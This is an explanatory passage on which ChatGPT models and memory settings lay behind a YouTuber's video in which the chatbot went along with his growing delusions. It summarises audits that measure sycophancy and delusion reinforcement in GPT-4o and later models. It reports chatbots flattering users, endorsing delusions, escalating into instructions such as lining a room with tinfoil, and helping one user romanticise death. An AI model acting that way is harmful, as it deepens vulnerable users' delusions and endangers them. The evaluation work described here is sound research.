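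## Which ChatGPT model and memory settings produced the replies

OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT at any time, so the replies in the video depend partly on when Burback used it. Miller gives the only known account of the models involved, which were GPT-4o and, briefly, GPT-5. Neither Miller nor Boing Boing says whether Burback paid for a subscription, had memory switched on, had written custom instructions (standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every chat), or kept to one long chat. A model's name might be visible on screen, but memory and custom instructions are in a settings menu that footage of a chat would not normally show.

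### The days when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT forum on Reddit filled with complaints almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that many users thought GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o.

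OpenAI soon gave way, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users. Accounts differ slightly on the timing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* reports that the model was back within 24 hours for subscribers to the paid Plus plan, while Platformer reports that on the Sunday Altman was still promising its return.

Miller places GPT-5's suggestion of psychological services in the short period when OpenAI "briefly switched users" to the new model, so Burback was probably using ChatGPT for the video in early August. Miller doesn't say whether Burback then went back to GPT-4o. Doing so would have been natural for someone making this video, and in August it would have required a paid subscription.

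The episode's one strength as a comparison between models is that the same man was telling the same story, presumably from the same account. But the GPT-5 replies may have come after the story had grown much stranger, and suggesting psychological help is easier to justify for a man who prays to a rock than for one who boasts about his infancy. A fair test would have sent both models the same message at the same point in the conversation, preferably several times. The model version probably affected the result, but the episode doesn't show how much.

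### What OpenAI changed before and after

On 10 April 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT could now "reference all your past conversations". Dupré writes in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, a Futurism article, that ChatGPT's recall had been far more limited until then. On 25 April, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for sycophancy. Georgetown Law dates the rollback to 29 April. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024.

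If Burback was filming in August, OpenAI had removed the April update, which it considered too flattering, more than three months earlier. That would make the video somewhat more damaging to the company, because the compliant replies would have come from the GPT-4o that remained. He was not necessarily using the November 2024 version, since OpenAI can change a model without renaming it.

OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT before the video came out. On 14 October, Altman promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, and said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". On 27 October, OpenAI said it had recently updated the default model to recognise distress better, and that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65–80%. Someone who watched the video in November and tried the same thing on the default model would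 have been using a different version of GPT-5 from the one Burback used in August.

OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Some of them objected that its replacement, GPT-5.2, was colder and had too many guardrails. Dupré later confirmed that GPT-4o is gone, so nobody can now repeat the stunt in ChatGPT with the model Miller names.

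OpenAI updated the model behind voice mode on a different schedule. In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model from the GPT-4o era, whose replies gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. OpenAI replaced it in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which Willison noted passes harder questions to GPT-5.5. The spoken replies in Burback's video therefore probably came from an older model, regardless of which one he had selected for typing. For most of a year after GPT-5's launch, viewers who spoke to ChatGPT could have been testing an older generation of model than viewers who typed the same words.

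### How a false premise gets into a new chat

A language model keeps nothing of its own from one chat to the next, so memory works by adding to the text that the model receives. In outline, and with invented details, a false premise could travel like this:

1. A user types that he was the smartest baby of 1996, and ChatGPT agrees.
2. The memory system saves a short note, such as "user was a child prodigy", or keeps the old chat available for later use. The note doesn't record that the claim was a boast, or that only ChatGPT had endorsed it.
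3. The user opens a new chat and asks where he could spend a quiet week.
4. The system places the note ahead of his question, as background about him.
5. The model recommends somewhere for a prodigy to think, and this second chat becomes material for a third.

By the fifth step, the user has stopped arguing for the premise and little prompts the model to correct it. A viewer who types Burback's opening line into a new account doesn't have this conversation history. With memory off, no history carries over to a new chat either, and the same line might get a joke or a polite correction.

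Burback may not have needed the memory feature, because ChatGPT works from the earlier messages in a chat, so a premise can persist for as long as the conversation does. According to Ward, within a few days ChatGPT had sent Burback to the desert and told him to stock up on baseball hats and line a hotel room with tinfoil. Minnis writes in an essay about the video that Burback ended up at home with foil over his bedroom, his bed and his electronics. All this could have happened in one very long chat or a series of shorter ones. Memory settings would matter much more if he used a series.

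Many people who have been through delusional spirals blame memory. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, was obsessed with ChatGPT for about six months. He had told it about growing up in an abusive religious community, and says it took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He told Futurism that he felt manipulated and had no logical explanation "other than the long-term memory". Dupré also spoke to a man whose former wife believes she found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He and another husband in a similar position compared dates, and both concluded that their marriages had started to break down after the April memory update.

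Plaintiffs make similar claims in court. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man, took his own life after long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. His family argues that GPT-4o stored information about him across conversations "in order to create deeper intimacy". According to Dupré, the chat logs show ChatGPT referring to past conversations about his childhood and interests while it helped him romanticise death. Another plaintiff, Jacquez, says in Futurism's *Reality Break* that OpenAI "took my data and used it against me". His complaint calls GPT-4o itself defective, so he doesn't blame memory alone.

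The dates the two husbands gave are weak evidence about memory in particular. The memory upgrade and the sycophantic update came out fifteen days apart, so a marriage that broke down that spring could fit the timing of either. People also look for a turning point after a crisis, and a dated product announcement is an easy one to choose.

A more mundane complaint is better evidence that ChatGPT's memory carries over old information when users don't want it to. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce while planning summer travel with ChatGPT. He told the Wall Street Journal that it kept bringing up his marriage in unrelated conversations for weeks and months afterwards. Del Rosario was not deluded and had no stake in a lawsuit. His experience supports the fourth step above, in which old information turns up in a new chat, but it doesn't show that such information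 makes anyone ill.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in matched conversations

Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the ChatGPT website that people ordinarily use and the API, a comparison that Burback's video could not provide. The API lets developers send messages to a model from their own software, and researchers usually prefer it because they can automate it.

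The team used 14 opening messages. In one, the user announced "I AM THE AXIS" and wanted to schedule tasks for a five-minute window in which clocks lined up. Others were about redacted vaccine contracts, staged UFO disclosures and a memory of the future. The team sent each opener to both models by both routes, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model, Kimi K2, wrote the user's messages, with instructions to play a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but should not be the main instigator. Burback instigated constantly, so the simulated user pushed less than he did.

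Two research assistants then graded every reply for four negative and four positive behaviours, giving each instance a strength from 1 to 3. These are some of the average scores per reply:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
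| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In the chat interface, GPT-4o's negative score was more than three times GPT-5's, which fits Miller's description of an older, more compliant model. The scores for referring users to help fit less well because the two models scored almost the same. However, GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased and peaked near the end. One assistant wrote that GPT-4o had recommended professional help early on, then "started to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh turn. If Burback was far into his story when GPT-5 took over, he would have reached the point where the two models differed most.

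GPT-4o may also have scored so much better in the chat interface than through the API because another model wrote some of the chat replies. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that this happened through the API. If Burback's chats predated this arrangement, the GPT-4o he used could have been worse than the audit's chat score suggests.

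GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply and was more likely to flatter than to push back. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, while continuing to type. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. It also gave dangerous replies to the clinicians who posed as patients in late 2025. ChatGPT can suggest psychological services, as Miller reports it did, and still agree with the user a good deal in the same conversation.

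The model called "GPT-5" behaved differently even within two months. The audit reused openers from Spiral-Bench, an automated test that had sent them to GPT-5 through the API in mid-August and found about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar order of magnitude. Burback probably first used GPT-5 in August too, but he used the app, and the audit gives good reason not to assume that the app and the API behaved alike.

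The audit had only 14 conversations in each condition, so the large difference it found between the two models is more reliable than small differences between individual scores. The graders also disagreed often. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 across all behaviours and only 0.09 for harmful advice, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This makes the audit weak evidence about instructions like the ones Burback received. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, which is much shorter than many real ones. The team used temporary chats so that one conversation would not affect the next, which meant they could not test memory. They suspect that memory contributes to the reinforcement of delusions, but their results apply only to ChatGPT without it.

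### Replaying real conversations to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from the transcripts of 18 users who reported psychological harm. The transcripts came from chat logs the same research group had studied earlier. The researchers gave a model the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and asked it to reply. An AI judge checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The researchers then discarded the reply and moved to the user's next message, again with the original transcript as the history. Every model was therefore tested on the same conversations, and its replies had no effect on the messages that followed.

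GPT-4o behaved much better in the rerun than the chatbots did in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Delusional behaviours, which include claims of sentience and metaphysical talk, appeared in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% originally. Sycophantic behaviours fell from 62.2% to 35.5%.

Selection explains at least part of this. Suppose a model endorses a false belief in half of its replies, at random. About one in eighteen stretches of ten replies will contain eight or more endorsements by luck. A researcher who reruns only those stretches should expect about five endorsements in each, even though the model hasn't changed. Moore and colleagues deliberately chose stretches that showed harmful behaviour, so they expected the rerun to look milder.

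The rest of the difference may come from what the replay left out. Moore and colleagues list OpenAI's hidden instructions to the model, additional context, memory from other conversations and different versions of GPT-4o. They warn that their test may underestimate how often these behaviours occur in real use. If Burback kept the most startling replies for his video, someone trying to reproduce it would probably get duller ones even with his exact settings, so a sensible answer would not show that Burback faked anything.

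GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, did much better than GPT-4o. It endorsed the user's delusion in 1.2% of replies in the stretches chosen for that behaviour, compared with 36.7% for the rerun GPT-4o. It attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 6.7%, compared with 45.1%. The second behaviour most closely matches what happened to Burback, when ChatGPT turned his claim about his infancy into a mission. GPT-5.4 still gave positive affirmation in 61.7% of replies and went along with metaphysical themes in 41.1%.

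These results also bear on the August episode. Moore and colleagues caution that a model might never reach such a point on its own, because the history it receives contains another chatbot's replies. If Burback carried on an existing chat when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5 received such a history, full of GPT-4o's encouragement. GPT-5.4's low scores show that a later model can avoid continuing in the same vein, which makes it more believable that GPT-5 stopped going along with the story in the way Miller describes, though the study did not test the original GPT-5.

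When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm by a user expressing suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Chatbots in longer conversations have usually shown more harmful behaviour already, so the researchers also adjusted for how often the behaviour had appeared in earlier replies. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with an increase of about four percentage points in delusional behaviours and about six in expressions of friendship, romance or a unique bond. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero.

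So a viewer who types one absurd claim into an empty chat is giving the model its easiest test, while Burback kept going for days. However, the study did not include a memory system. It added old messages from one conversation, which only roughly approximates notes carried over from many.

DelusionEval does not cover the GPT-6 models that OpenAI had released by late 2026, and its results show that newer models are not always better. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours in about half of its replies, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4. The GPT-6 models could do better or worse than GPT-5.4, and nobody can tell which from a video made with GPT-4o in 2025.
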